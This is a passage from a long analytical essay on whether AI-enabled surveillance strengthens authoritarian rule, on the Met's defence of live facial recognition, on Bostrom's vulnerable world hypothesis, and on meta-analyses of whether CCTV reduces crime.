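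This reply is strong when the government wants to find organisers. If the same twelve phones are in one flat every Tuesday evening, it hardly matters what their owners post. It is weaker when the government wants to know how much discontent there is. Movement and shopping records might show that a man goes to work and buys less meat than last year, but not whether he would join a crowd if one formed, which he may not know himself. In the autumn of 1989, the East German leadership badly needed to know whether people would join the crowds.

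Opponents can also mislead the state about their plans. Hassan, a political scientist at MIT who studied Sudan's uprising, found that activists sometimes manipulated their own public information about protests to create confusion. They expected the confusion to hurt the security forces' response more than it hurt the movement.

Behavioural data might still help a ruler learn what his own officials hide or distort. Deng and colleagues describe local cadres who exaggerate or invent minor problems, such as poor restaurant hygiene, to take credit for solving them, and who leave serious protests out of their reports. A count of the phones in a town square doesn't depend on the mayor's honesty if it goes straight to the capital. In China, though, local governments cover about 85% of domestic security spending and paid to build the high-tech system, so they have many chances to interfere.

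Officials in Henan province reportedly misused the pandemic health code system in 2022. The code, a colour on each person's phone, decided whether they could travel. When depositors at some rural banks there tried to travel to protest about their frozen savings, their codes turned red. The false information came from officials rather than the depositors, and anybody in Beijing who trusted the codes would have mistaken a banking scandal for a health risk.

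### Whether watching people can provoke them

In Dragu and Lupu's model, better surveillance helps a government catch opponents early. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*, published in the American Journal of Political Science, adds a second effect. In its model, a government that doesn't start out well informed has to decide whether to repress. Through surveillance it learns who the dissidents are, but also something about how good or bad the status quo is. Citizens know this, so they see surveillance as both a threat and a way to get the government's attention.

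Suppose a factory poisons a river and everyone in the town reads the same report about it. If the government isn't watching, complaining achieves little. If it is, complaining is more dangerous, because citizens expect better-informed governments to repress more, but it is also more likely to have some effect. Everyone learns the same thing at the same time, so they can act together without meeting. In Nandong's model this can happen even if people don't care whether others join in. Because they are all reacting to the same report, the government learns less from their protest than it would from the same number of independent complaints, and so on average it represses less.

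The result holds only if citizens have access to public information, which a government can take away by censoring the report, and have something to gain from being noticed, as people with a complaint about wages or pollution often do. If the government would jail anyone who complained, being noticed would only be a danger. Nandong concludes that advanced surveillance technology works better or worse depending on how much repression people expect, so the same cameras might silence people in one country and not in another. The model probably fits appeals to a government better than attempts to overthrow it.

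Some historical evidence points the same way. Hager and Krakowski (2021), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, used formerly classified records from communist Poland and found that communities exposed to secret police officers organised more protests but committed less sabotage. Because the police may have sent officers to places that were already restless, the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that affected where the officers were but should not have affected protest in any other way. Interviews and archives suggested that surveillance made people angry and gave them a reason to show openly where they stood. Surveillance seems to have deterred resistance that depended on secrecy and encouraged open resistance.

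Automated surveillance may not cause the same anger, because people rarely see it. Xu (2023) argues that digital surveillance in China reduces political participation and can spread quickly without much resistance because it is less intrusive than human informers. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents in China. Support for digital surveillance fell when people learned that the state meant to use it for monitoring and repression, and it fell most for intrusive tools such as phone monitoring. People who disapprove in a survey may not protest. Still, the two findings are consistent, since people object when they know about surveillance and feel its intrusion, and a government can often keep them from knowing. It has more trouble hiding the consequences, such as arrests or red health codes.

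Even a very large backlash may not remove a regime. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the hijab rules. Many women kept breaking them, and in January 2026 millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras did not prevent or end the uprising, and the regime still needed thousands of people willing to shoot. Writers who fear AI-enabled coups worry that machines could do the shooting as well.

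### How fast institutions change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but they expect clinical trials to still take years unless somebody reforms them. They say many AI company chiefs believe instead that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks.

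A security ministry has its own bottlenecks. It has to connect databases that belong to rival departments, work out who takes the blame for a wrongful arrest, and persuade officers to use a system that might replace them. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. Matching a number plate has a checkable answer, but a judgement about whether a colonel will stay loyal can't be checked until it is too late to act on it.

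The argument is less reassuring about dictatorships than about hospitals, because an autocrat can often override several of the bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues mention, such as regulation, professional norms and political opposition. Governments can also move fast when they are frightened enough, as China did when its health codes spread across most of the country within months in 2020. Slow change is also not the same as a limit. If a police force takes fifteen years to reorganise itself around AI, the people it watches have fifteen years to prepare, but they may still end up just as closely watched.

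In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi go further, treating AI as a way of reorganising relations between people, like markets and bureaucracies. They deny that even artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a ruler who adopts AI will still depend on people, such as the engineers who maintain it and the companies that supply it. But for somebody worried about concentrated power, the number of people matters too. A regime that depended on 500 engineers instead of 91,000 Stasi employees would still have a human organisation, but far fewer people could refuse to cooperate.

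### What would count against this view

Pei's argument would be much less convincing if China stopped using informants and grid workers but kept the same degree of control. Researchers could check for this by repeating his count in later yearbooks, if counties keep publishing them. The argument would also be weaker if a government without a mass party reached roughly Chinese levels of control using purchased equipment. Security agencies still employ many people in 2026, but this is much weaker evidence for his argument, because institutions that change slowly would still employ them even if software could already do the work.

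The claim about censorship is the easiest to test. Researchers could repeat Yang's experiment with a current language model and posts from a political crisis. If accuracy no longer fell as repression rose, the authoritarian data problem would no longer protect people who use coded language, though rulers might still misjudge those who keep quiet. Researchers could test the backlash argument by looking for the Polish pattern in places where the new surveillance is mostly automated. If protest fell there along with sabotage, the Polish result would probably apply only to police whom people could see.

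It is harder to tell whether rulers are getting better informed. The nationwide protests of 2022 apparently caught the Chinese leadership off guard despite its cameras and informants, and a run of similar surprises in heavily monitored countries would support the sceptics. A lack of surprises would be more difficult to interpret, because outsiders would see no protests whether a government had foreseen trouble and quietly lowered a tax or moved a factory, or had been lucky.

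## The view that surveillance protects the public and can be governed

Pei and the other sceptics think software will help rulers less than people fear. Many police leaders in democracies hope it will greatly help them catch dangerous people they cannot find now. They accept that a bad government could misuse the same tools, but think courts, regulators and police rules can prevent this.

This view holds only if the technology prevents serious harm, because otherwise nothing justifies checking so many innocent people. The limits on its use also have to last, so that, for example, nobody later adds strike organisers to a watchlist of wanted rapists.

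### Fewer officers, more software

Sir Mark Rowley, the commissioner of London's Metropolitan Police, is probably the view's best-known defender in Britain. Part of his case is that a shrinking force cannot deal with modern crime unless it can deploy technology faster. In February 2026 he told MPs that budget pressure had forced the Met to shrink by 3,300 people and that protests had taken up nearly 80,000 officer days over the past year, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

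Rowley said in *The Commissioner's full speech on the Met's use of technology*, delivered that June, that detectives had used software to search more than 16,000 hours of camera footage in 23 major investigations, saving 454 officer days. Watching all of it at normal speed would take about 2,000 eight-hour days, so the saving was useful but partial. He also complained that politicians protect the budget for officers' salaries and cut everything else. The Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents officers, accused him of suggesting that there were too many of them and that they earned too much, according to Police Professional's *MPS and Federation clash over technology versus officer numbers* (2026). Rowley wants to replace some labour with software. That worries people who study dictatorships, but he sees it as a way to catch more criminals on the same budget.

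Rowley argues that several safeguards keep live facial recognition proportionate. He told Wexler (2026), in *London Metropolitan Police Commissioner Sir Mark Rowley on crime reduction strategies*, that the watchlist holds people whom the police or courts want to arrest and some people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, rather than every photograph the Met has collected. The software immediately and permanently deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). A Metropolitan Police leaflet adds that staff delete the watchlist after every operation. Officers also review every alert. In April 2026 the High Court found the policy compatible with human rights law, as Local Government Lawyer reported.

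Human review does little good if staff skip it, as they did in some of the systems that Sania and colleagues compared. London's officers do seem to use their judgement. In the year to September 2025, the system wrongly flagged ten people, and officers let four of them walk past.

The watchlist includes more than wanted people. In July 2025 the cameras in Lewisham flagged a man with a suspended sentence for harassment and stalking. He wasn't wanted for a new crime, but a court had banned him from hiding his browsing history. Officers found a private browsing app on him, and he went to prison for 20 months. Big Brother Watch (2025), a campaign group, objects that most of the people the cameras flag are not serious wanted criminals. Rowley replies that one in three of the registered sex offenders stopped were breaching their conditions, and that the police had not been detecting these breaches.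 At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, however, the figure was three out of 30.

### Compared to what?

The American legal scholar Jane Bambauer argues that critics of police technology should ask "compared to what?" Without face recognition, police rely on witnesses, who sometimes pick out the wrong person, and on stops and searches, which may depend on an officer's hunch. An algorithm makes mistakes too, but it might be less biased than these methods and bother fewer innocent people.

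Rowley told Wexler that in a year when three million people walked past the cameras, the police made 1,135 arrests and the system made eight false identifications. Officers stopped four of the people misidentified, for a minute or two each. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* later gave 12 false alerts for "last year", which is still very few. Rowley also says an alert is nearly three times as likely to lead to an arrest as a conventional stop and search. Nearly half of the alerts in 2024–25 led to arrests, which implies that about one search in six leads to an arrest.

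Comparing arrest rates overstates the benefit of the cameras. Their arrest rate is high partly because they flag only people the police already had a reason to look for. A search may find a knife on a teenager the police have never heard of, which face recognition can't do, so it is uncertain whether the cameras replace searches or add to them. If officers search as many people as before, the police are scanning three million faces on top of those searches. Evidence that searches fell where the cameras operate would make Rowley's case much stronger.

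People also disagree about whether a scan is an intrusion. Rowley counts the people officers stop by mistake, whereas critics count everyone who walks past, and some say the practice undermines the presumption of innocence, as Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports. Police in London scanned about 2,600 faces for each arrest. Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces for 117 arrests in 2024 and 2025, according to Statewatch, or nearly 19,000 for each arrest. Even someone who thinks a scan is a very small intrusion might accept London's ratio but not Essex's.

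The claim about bias is harder to judge. Eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But even if 40% of the people who passed the cameras were Black, about three times their share of London's population, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about one time in 80. So there may well be a bias. It could still do less harm than biased searches, because the false alerts affected so few people and led to no arrests. Rowley told the Home Affairs Committee that stop and search had been enormously important to Black Londoners' relations with the police since the 1980s.

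### Evidence of harm prevented

London had 97 homicides in 2025, its lowest rate per head on record, and Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* partly credits facial recognition. But the Met was also arresting drug dealers and seizing more guns, so the drop is weak evidence for the effect of any one tactic.

Rowley has better evidence for a different use of software. The Met takes everyone it has recorded as a suspect in violence against women and girls over the past year or two, combines what it knows about each, and scores them to find the 100 most dangerous. Detectives then reopen unproven cases, seek court orders and investigate the men's other crimes. Rowley told Wexler that the criminologists Larry Sherman and John MacDonald had found, using something like a randomised trial, that this cut the harm the men caused by about half compared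 with normal tactics. That is a large effect on serious crime, but it doesn't show how much the software contributed. A hundred dangerous men might have done less harm under that much police attention however the Met had picked them. Comparing them with men chosen by experienced detectives would help to show what the software adds.

### Whether the limits last

Deleting data about people who don't match is the most important safeguard against political control. If the system keeps nothing about them, a minister can't use it to find out who went to a meeting last month. But whoever runs the system could change that rule without installing any new cameras.

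So far the limits on data have held better than the limits on where the police use facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police started with vans, then tested fixed cameras, and announced in June 2026 that it would make them routine in central London and that it intended to extend them to the rest of the city. In May it used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time. A page on its website describes a six-month trial in which a small number of officers can use facial recognition to identify a person. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, expects the technology to spread into existing camera networks, body-worn cameras and drones (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026).

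None of this is evidence of abuse. Rowley says the technology is for catching criminals, and each new use could catch more of them. About 80% of Londoners support live facial recognition, by the Met's figures. Less reassuringly, Rowley also says policing will fail if it has to wait for legislation each time a new capability or use appears, because Parliament is too slow. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, asked why the Met was expanding before strong legislation existed. If technology does move too fast for Parliament, the police will mostly be setting their own limits.

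Software can also help control the police. Before proposing to combine data about criminals, the Met and the software company Palantir tested the method on the force's own staff of about 45,000, looking for signs of misconduct. Somebody has to be willing to investigate what the software finds, and a ruler could use the same tool to look for disloyal officers. Still, a force that can find its corrupt members depends less on colleagues to report them.

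### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Rowley is concerned with crimes such as rape and theft. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a harm so large that people might accept almost any surveillance to prevent it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

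Nuclear weapons could have been such a technology, but they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed all the world's glass and metal, and somebody would have used it.

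His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no global authority can reliably settle the most serious conflicts between states, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

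Ordinary policing would not be enough in the glass-and-metal case because some people can't be deterred. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, which would be over 8,000 people today. Reducing their number would not help much. Nobody knows whether a new technology would need thousands of such people or only one before it became fatal to civilisation. If each power of ten is equally likely, halving their number covers only log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one power of ten. That is 10% of a range of three powers of ten and 5% of a range of six, which fits Bostrom's estimate that halving the group would cut the risk by 5 or 10%. By the same arithmetic, police who stopped nine plotters in ten would remove only between a sixth and a third of the risk, so removing most of it would require near-perfect interception.

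Bostrom sketches what this might take and calls it the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. AI classifies what the wearer is doing. When something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officers for abuse. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how else governments could use such a system.

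He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world GDP, and savings on police, courts and prisons might pay for it. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and the budget also depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged each person once a year and an officer needed five minutes to check, about 400,000 full-time officers could handle the checks. If it wrongly flagged everyone once a week, the checks would require about 21 million officers, whose wages could use up most of the budget.

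The authorities would also have to specify what the software should look for. It might detect somebody assembling a familiar kind of bomb, but Bostrom is concerned with new discoveries, and the authorities would have to learn a new method before they could detect its use. They might then have to explain it to a great many freedom officers, any of whom could leak it. Bostrom accepts that the feasibility of such surveillance depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from innocent activity.

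### His warning about tyranny

Bostrom warns that better social control could protect despotic regimes from rebellion, and that people who think everything they say is on record may become bland and guarded. His argument also requires strong global governance, because an attack could begin in a single country that refused to monitor its citizens. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never let anyone try an alternative. This is close to the stable totalitarianism that Forethought's researchers think AI could make possible.

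Bostrom argues against waiting until the danger is clear, because the surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. Governments could instead build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, although he admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler only has to switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system operates, and letting each official see only the information they need. A well-designed project begun in calm times might also prevent a worse one that a frightened government would rush through in a crisis. All this gives what he calls a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance, one that other considerations may outweigh.

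Critics have sometimes missed this qualification. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, described Bostrom's plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote. Its author conceded that the wording was sloppy after a reader pointed out that Bostrom discusses the dangers. A commenter on an earlier draft of Bostrom's paper, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, had predicted that people would report the panopticon as a policy recommendation.

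A more serious objection is that governments are among the most likely causes of a catastrophe. Bostrom accepts that domestic surveillance may do nothing to stop states from attacking one another and could make wars worse, since the bloodiest have depended on strong governments. In a footnote, he imagines rulers who would kill much of their own population to stay in power. Doing so would usually risk revolt and economic collapse, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove both risks. He adds that the same technology would probably also weaken the motive, because the rulers could keep power without killing anyone and would have plenty of wealth to share.

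He also proposes narrower measures than near-universal monitoring. Governments could start with biotechnology by tracking dangerous materials and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. These measures would affect only thousands of specialists. They would work as long as mass killing required equipment or skills that few people have, but they would not help if glass, metal and a battery were enough.

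## Whether cameras reduce crime

Rowley's case depends on surveillance preventing serious harm, and arrest figures can't show whether it does. Ordinary street cameras offer a better test, because criminologists have compared places with and without them since the 1970s. Most of these closed-circuit television (CCTV) systems record pictures and may also send them to a control room, where someone may be watching. They have no recognition software, so they show what cameras achieve without AI.

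Britain bought CCTV cameras before anyone had good evidence on whether they reduced crime. From 1996 to 1998, more than three-quarters of the Home Office's crime prevention spending went to CCTV. Part of the justification was a handful of apparently successful schemes. Evaluators of these schemes had usually compared crime in one place before and after the cameras were installed, which can't separate the effect of cameras from a general fall in crime.

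*Crime prevention effects of closed circuit television* (Welsh and Farrington, 2002), a review published by the Home Office, included an evaluation only if cameras were the main measure, if it counted crimes before and after their installation in both an area with cameras and a comparable area without them, and if each area had at least 20 crimes beforehand. Only 22 of 46 evaluations qualified. Of the 24 rejected, 17 had no comparison area. The weaker studies made cameras look more effective than the stronger ones did.

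Their update, *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime* (2008), used nearly identical rules and was also published as a journal article, *Public Area CCTV and Crime Prevention* (2009). Eric Piza, an American criminologist, then led a third review with both of them and Amanda Thomas. It came out as a report for Sweden's crime prevention council, *CCTV and Crime Prevention* (2018), and then as an article, *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (2019).

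### How the reviews measure the effect

Suppose crime falls from 100 offences to 80 in a district that gets cameras, and from 100 to 92 in a similar district that doesn't. The reviewers compare the two changes in a single ratio:

(before, with cameras × after, without) ÷ (after, with cameras × before, without) = (100 × 92) ÷ (80 × 100) = 1.15

A ratio of 1 means the cameras made no difference, and a ratio above 1 means crime fell more, or rose less, where there were cameras. Dividing 1 by the ratio gives 0.87, so the district with cameras had about 13% less crime than if it had followed the trend in the other district, with 80 offences instead of 92.

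One result like this proves very little, because the number of crimes also varies by chance. The formula Welsh and Farrington used in 2008 gives this example a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.82, which covers effects from 38% more crime to 45% less. With ten times as many crimes in each district, the interval would be 0.96 to 1.38, which still includes 1, or no effect. The areas in their studies had about 760 crimes on average. Most single evaluations are therefore too small to detect a 13% fall reliably, which is a good reason to pool them. A pooled ratio is an average weighted toward the more precise studies.

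| Review | Evaluations that qualified | Evaluations pooled | Pooled ratio | 95% interval | Crime compared with areas without cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 22 | 18 | 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.06 | 4% lower |
| 2009 | 44 | 41 | 1.19 | 1.08 to 1.32 | 16% lower |
| 2019 | 80 | 76 | about 1.15 | excludes 1 | 13% lower |

The three reviews share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be. The rise in the estimated reduction from 4% to 16% probably reflects a change in method rather than better cameras. In 2002, Welsh and Farrington weighted each study only by its own sampling error, so a few large town-centre studies dominated the average. In the later review they assumed that the true effect differs from place to place, which gave more weight to small studies, including several very favourable ones from car parks. That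 assumption was reasonable because the results varied far more than chance would explain, and it implies that the narrow confidence interval in 2002 overstated the precision of the estimate.

The average is a poor guide to what a particular town should expect. Of the 41 evaluations pooled in the 2009 review, 15 found significantly less crime, 3 found significantly more, and 23 found no significant change.

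### Car parks, town centres and violence

Much of the evidence that cameras reduce crime comes from car parks. The 2009 review found 51% less crime in them, and no significant reduction in any other setting for which it pooled results. Piza's team later found a reduction in residential areas as well, according to a trade-press interview with him, SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018).

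| Setting | 2009 review | 2019 review |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 51% lower | Significant reduction, the largest of any setting |
| Residential areas | Two studies with opposite results | Significant reduction |
| Public housing | 7% lower, not significant | No clear effect |
| City and town centres | 7% lower, not significant | Not significant on average |
| Public transport | 23% lower, not significant | Not significant |

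Many of the studies measured several types of crime. When the 2019 team kept only the largest effect from each study, city centres showed a 17% reduction. Piza treats this as an upper bound, and it is a generous one, because a study that measures eight types of crime will often find that one fell by chance.

Car parks suit cameras because cameras can cover nearly all of the space. But all six car park schemes in the 2009 review also included other measures, such as lighting, fencing or security staff. The largest, Hawkeye, covered 57 railway station car parks. Crime there fell 73%, from 794 offences to 214, compared with a 10% fall at station car parks nationally, but it is unclear how much the cameras contributed. In Hartlepool, theft of cars fell 59% in car parks with cameras and 16% in those without, but the difference shrank over time.

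Cameras tended to reduce vehicle crime, other property crime and drug crime. The 2019 review found no significant effect on violence or disorder. The 2009 review also found no significant effect on violence across 23 evaluations (ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.10). These findings matter for Rowley's argument because it relies more on rape, stalking and murder than on car theft.

Cameras could still reduce violence slightly without the result showing it, because they can also raise recorded crime by revealing offences that nobody would have reported. The Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) lists this as one reason cameras might appear not to work. A British study of several town centres found that police recorded more violence after cameras were installed, compared with places without them, while hospital emergency departments treated fewer assault victims. The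 researchers thought the police were hearing about more fights and reaching them sooner.

In Cambridge, recorded crime fell by 14% in the city centre after the council put up 30 cameras, and by 27% in a shopping area without cameras. In surveys, the share of people who said someone had threatened, insulted or attacked them rose by about two percentage points in both places. Welsh and Farrington, who worked on the evaluation, concluded that the cameras may have had no effect on crime but increased reporting or recording, which would explain the smaller fall in the city centre.

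The Youth Endowment Fund, which works to prevent youth violence in England and Wales, estimates that cameras have a low impact on violent crime and has low confidence in the estimate. It advises against making cameras a priority in plans to reduce violence. In the United States, surveillance technology probably played a minimal role in the fall in homicides, according to *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology* (Piza, 2026), a September paper for a meeting on the decline.

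### Problems with the comparisons

Councils tend to install cameras after a bad year. If a street that normally has 100 burglaries a year has 130 one year, gets cameras and returns to 100, burglary has fallen 23% even if the cameras had no effect. This is called regression to the mean, and a comparison with an area that had an ordinary year won't reveal it. Few of the studies in the first two reviews tried to correct for it.

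Some comparison areas were also poor matches. In Cambridge, before the cameras were installed, 26% of the people interviewed in the city centre had been victims in the past year, compared with 11% in the area without cameras. Other comparison areas had some cameras, which would usually make cameras look less effective than they are. Newcastle put two in the police beats used for comparison, and in Bradford the neighbouring car parks had partial coverage for the last four months of the study.

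Cameras may also move crime elsewhere. Suppose they push ten offences from one district into the next, which happens to be the comparison area. Offences fall from 100 to 90 in the district with cameras and rise from 100 to 110 in the other. The ratio is 1.22, which looks like an 18% reduction, though the cameras have prevented nothing. Cameras can also reduce crime in the surrounding streets, because offenders don't know exactly where the cameras are and avoid those streets as well. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits, and it makes cameras look less effective if the comparison area is next door. To detect these effects, a study needs an area with cameras, one beside it, and a comparable one further away. Few of the early studies had all three.

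Cameras seem to push crime into nearby areas less often than they reduce it there. Of 50 studies in the 2019 review, 6 found displacement and 15 found diffusion of benefits, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*. Studies that look at neighbouring streets can miss shifts to other types of crime, though. In Birmingham, offenders seem to have switched from robbing people to breaking into vehicles.

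Publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often, would make the pooled figures too high. Welsh and Farrington also searched for unpublished reports, and more than half of the evaluations they pooled for the 2009 review found no significant change. But they could not have found an evaluation that a council cancelled halfway because it was going badly. The research funder 3ie rates its confidence in Piza and colleagues' review as low.

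Most of the evidence comes from two countries. In the 2009 review, 34 of the 41 pooled evaluations were British, and they showed a 19% reduction in crime, while the seven from elsewhere showed none. The 2019 review included 34 evaluations from Britain and 24 from the United States, according to the College of Policing. The American studies showed no significant effect, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of that review. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of scheme studied, since every car park in the 2009 review was British. But British town centres also did somewhat better than foreign ones, with a ratio of 1.11 against 0.97. There is very little evidence for predicting what cameras do in cities such as Lagos or Jakarta.

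The best-designed studies differ from the rest on where cameras work. *Surveillance cameras and crime* (Alexandrie, 2017) reviewed only randomised trials and natural experiments, seven in all, in which something unrelated to crime determined where the cameras went. Crime fell by 24% to 28% in public streets and urban subway stations, but not in car parks or suburban stations. The 2019 review found almost the reverse. There were only one or two studies for each kind of place, so the difference may be due to chance. But if lighting and guards caused most of the fall in crime in the British car parks, studies that isolated the cameras' effect would find little in car parks, as these did.

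### Live watching and help from people

The 2019 team also compared ways of running cameras. Schemes with active monitoring, in which someone watches live, had about 15% less crime than their comparison areas. Schemes in which police checked recordings afterwards had no significant reduction. Schemes that combined cameras with several other measures, such as better lighting, fencing and signs, had about 34% less crime. Cameras alone or with just one other measure had no significant effect, according to the College of Policing. Piza's recent paper also lists directed police patrols among the useful additions.

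These comparisons are weaker than they look. No one assigned live watching at random, and a council that pays for a staffed control room may also have better cameras, better coverage and a better relationship with its police. The 34% figure is for cameras combined with other measures. Street lighting, fencing and patrols might achieve a similar figure without cameras, and pooling the camera studies can't rule that out.

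Piza's update covers 12 controlled evaluations published after the review. Six found significant reductions, which isn't a bad result, because by the arithmetic above a study with a thousand crimes in each area would detect a real 13% fall only about one time in three. The more interesting result is that four of those six had combined cameras with something else, such as directed patrols or improved lighting and signs. Two evaluations in which the only addition was plate readers or gunshot sensors found no significant reduction.

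There is direct evidence that live watching helps police catch people in the act. In Newark, New Jersey, Piza and his colleagues found that 33.1% of the crimes in progress spotted by camera operators led to enforcement on the scene, against 17.0% of those reported through 911 calls. Part of the gap may arise because operators see an offence while it is happening, whereas a victim may call after the thief has gone. The difference was not significant for violent crime.

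### A missing watcher or a missing officer

Software can now watch every camera all day, which no council could pay people to do. If live watching is what makes cameras effective, AI should cut crime by making thousands of passive cameras active in places where they now have no effect. But in the 2018 interview, Piza said live watching is valuable because operators can get police to the scene before a situation becomes seriously violent. If too few officers are free to go, software that detects more fights will only add to the calls waiting for a response.

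The early studies give some support to the first prediction, because much of the monitoring they called active was very thin. On one British housing estate, each operator had 148 cameras. Someone watching around the clock could have given each camera about ten minutes a day on average. Recorded crime rose by 14% there, while it fell by 13% on a comparable estate. On another estate, with 25 to 40 cameras per operator, crime fell by 10%, while it rose by 21% in the comparison area. But the pattern isn't consistent. Operators at the Hawkeye car parks had 123 to 153 cameras each, and Hawkeye had the best result of all the car parks. Crime Prevention Victoria, an Australian state body, summarises the 2019 team's advice as installing fewer cameras so that staff can watch them, though AI might make that advice obsolete.

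Other early studies also suggest that watching the cameras is not enough without officers to respond. The public housing schemes in the 2009 review all had live monitoring, but together they produced no significant reduction in crime. In one New York project, police officers watched 105 cameras day and night, yet total recorded crime stayed the same while it fell by 5% in a similar project without cameras. Serious crime did fall more in the project with cameras. An older New York experiment made watching almost free. In the 1970s, three apartment buildings sent pictures from their lobbies and lifts to every resident's television. Crime fell from 32 incidents to 29 over three months, compared with a fall from 26 to 21 in three buildings without cameras. These numbers are far too small to show whether the cameras worked, but they give little reason to think that extra watching was enough.

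A competing explanation is that thieves may have stayed away because they thought someone was watching. Nick Tilley, who evaluated the British car parks in the 1990s, found that the chance of being caught had not really increased. The pictures were too blurred to identify anyone, and the schemes rarely sent security staff anywhere useful. The cameras could still have worked for a while without a watcher or an officer, with the benefit fading as thieves learned how small the risk was. If so, smarter cameras would help mainly by actually increasing the chance of being caught.

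A randomised trial could separate these possibilities. Piza and his colleagues mention a 2015 trial that tested cameras as part of a patrol strategy, but it combined watching with patrols, so it can't show which one mattered. A better design would randomly assign areas that already have cameras to four groups.

| What the area gets | If cameras lacked a watcher | If cameras lacked an officer to respond |
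|---|---|---|
| Cameras as they are now | No change | No change |
| Software that alerts the control room | Less crime | No change |
| Officers reserved for that area's calls | Little change | Less crime |
| Both | About the same as software alone | About the same as officers alone |

If crime fell only in the areas with both, cameras would have lacked a watcher and an officer, and AI would be worth buying only with the staff to act on it. The reserved officers should wait just outside the area until they get a call, since patrols can deter crime simply by being visible. All four groups should have the same signs about cameras, so that any difference comes from what happens after an offence begins and not from what the signs lead people to expect. (Political control might give a different answer, because a state can arrest an organiser weeks after the software picks him out.)

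The trial would need about 200 areas, probably in several cities, because Welsh and Farrington's rule of thumb is that random assignment needs at least 50 units in each group to even out other differences. The areas would need streets between them where researchers could look for displaced crime. The trial should run for at least two years, because the benefit in Hartlepool shrank over time.

A study of whether AI cameras reduce crime couldn't rely on police records alone. Software that detects scuffles will create records of offences nobody would have reported, so recorded crime could rise even where the software was reducing crime. The researchers would also need victim surveys and figures from hospital emergency departments.

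## Whether automated recognition adds to what cameras achieve

An ordinary street camera doesn't alert anyone when it films a stolen car. A number-plate reader can do so within seconds, and live facial recognition can do much the same for a wanted person. Gunshot sensors use microphones to locate gunfire, so the police don't have to wait for a call. If most cameras achieve little because nobody is watching them, all three technologies should do better.

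Police forces and vendors usually defend these systems with examples of crimes they helped to solve. Flock Safety, a large American seller of plate readers, has claimed to be instrumental in solving 10% of reported crime in the United States. Koebler (2024), in *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, reported that a researcher who oversaw the company's study was now questioning how Flock had conducted it. The police might have solved many of those crimes anyway, so it is more useful to compare crime or clearance rates in places with and without the technology. The clearance rate is the share of reported crimes that police close, usually by arresting someone.

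### Plate readers on patrol cars

The best-designed studies of plate readers are more than a decade old and tested readers mounted on police cars. The criminologist Cynthia Lum and her colleagues sent patrols with readers to places with a lot of car theft and detected no effect on theft. In the randomised experiment described in *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), officers with readers recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests, but thefts did not fall, according to a summary in City Journal.

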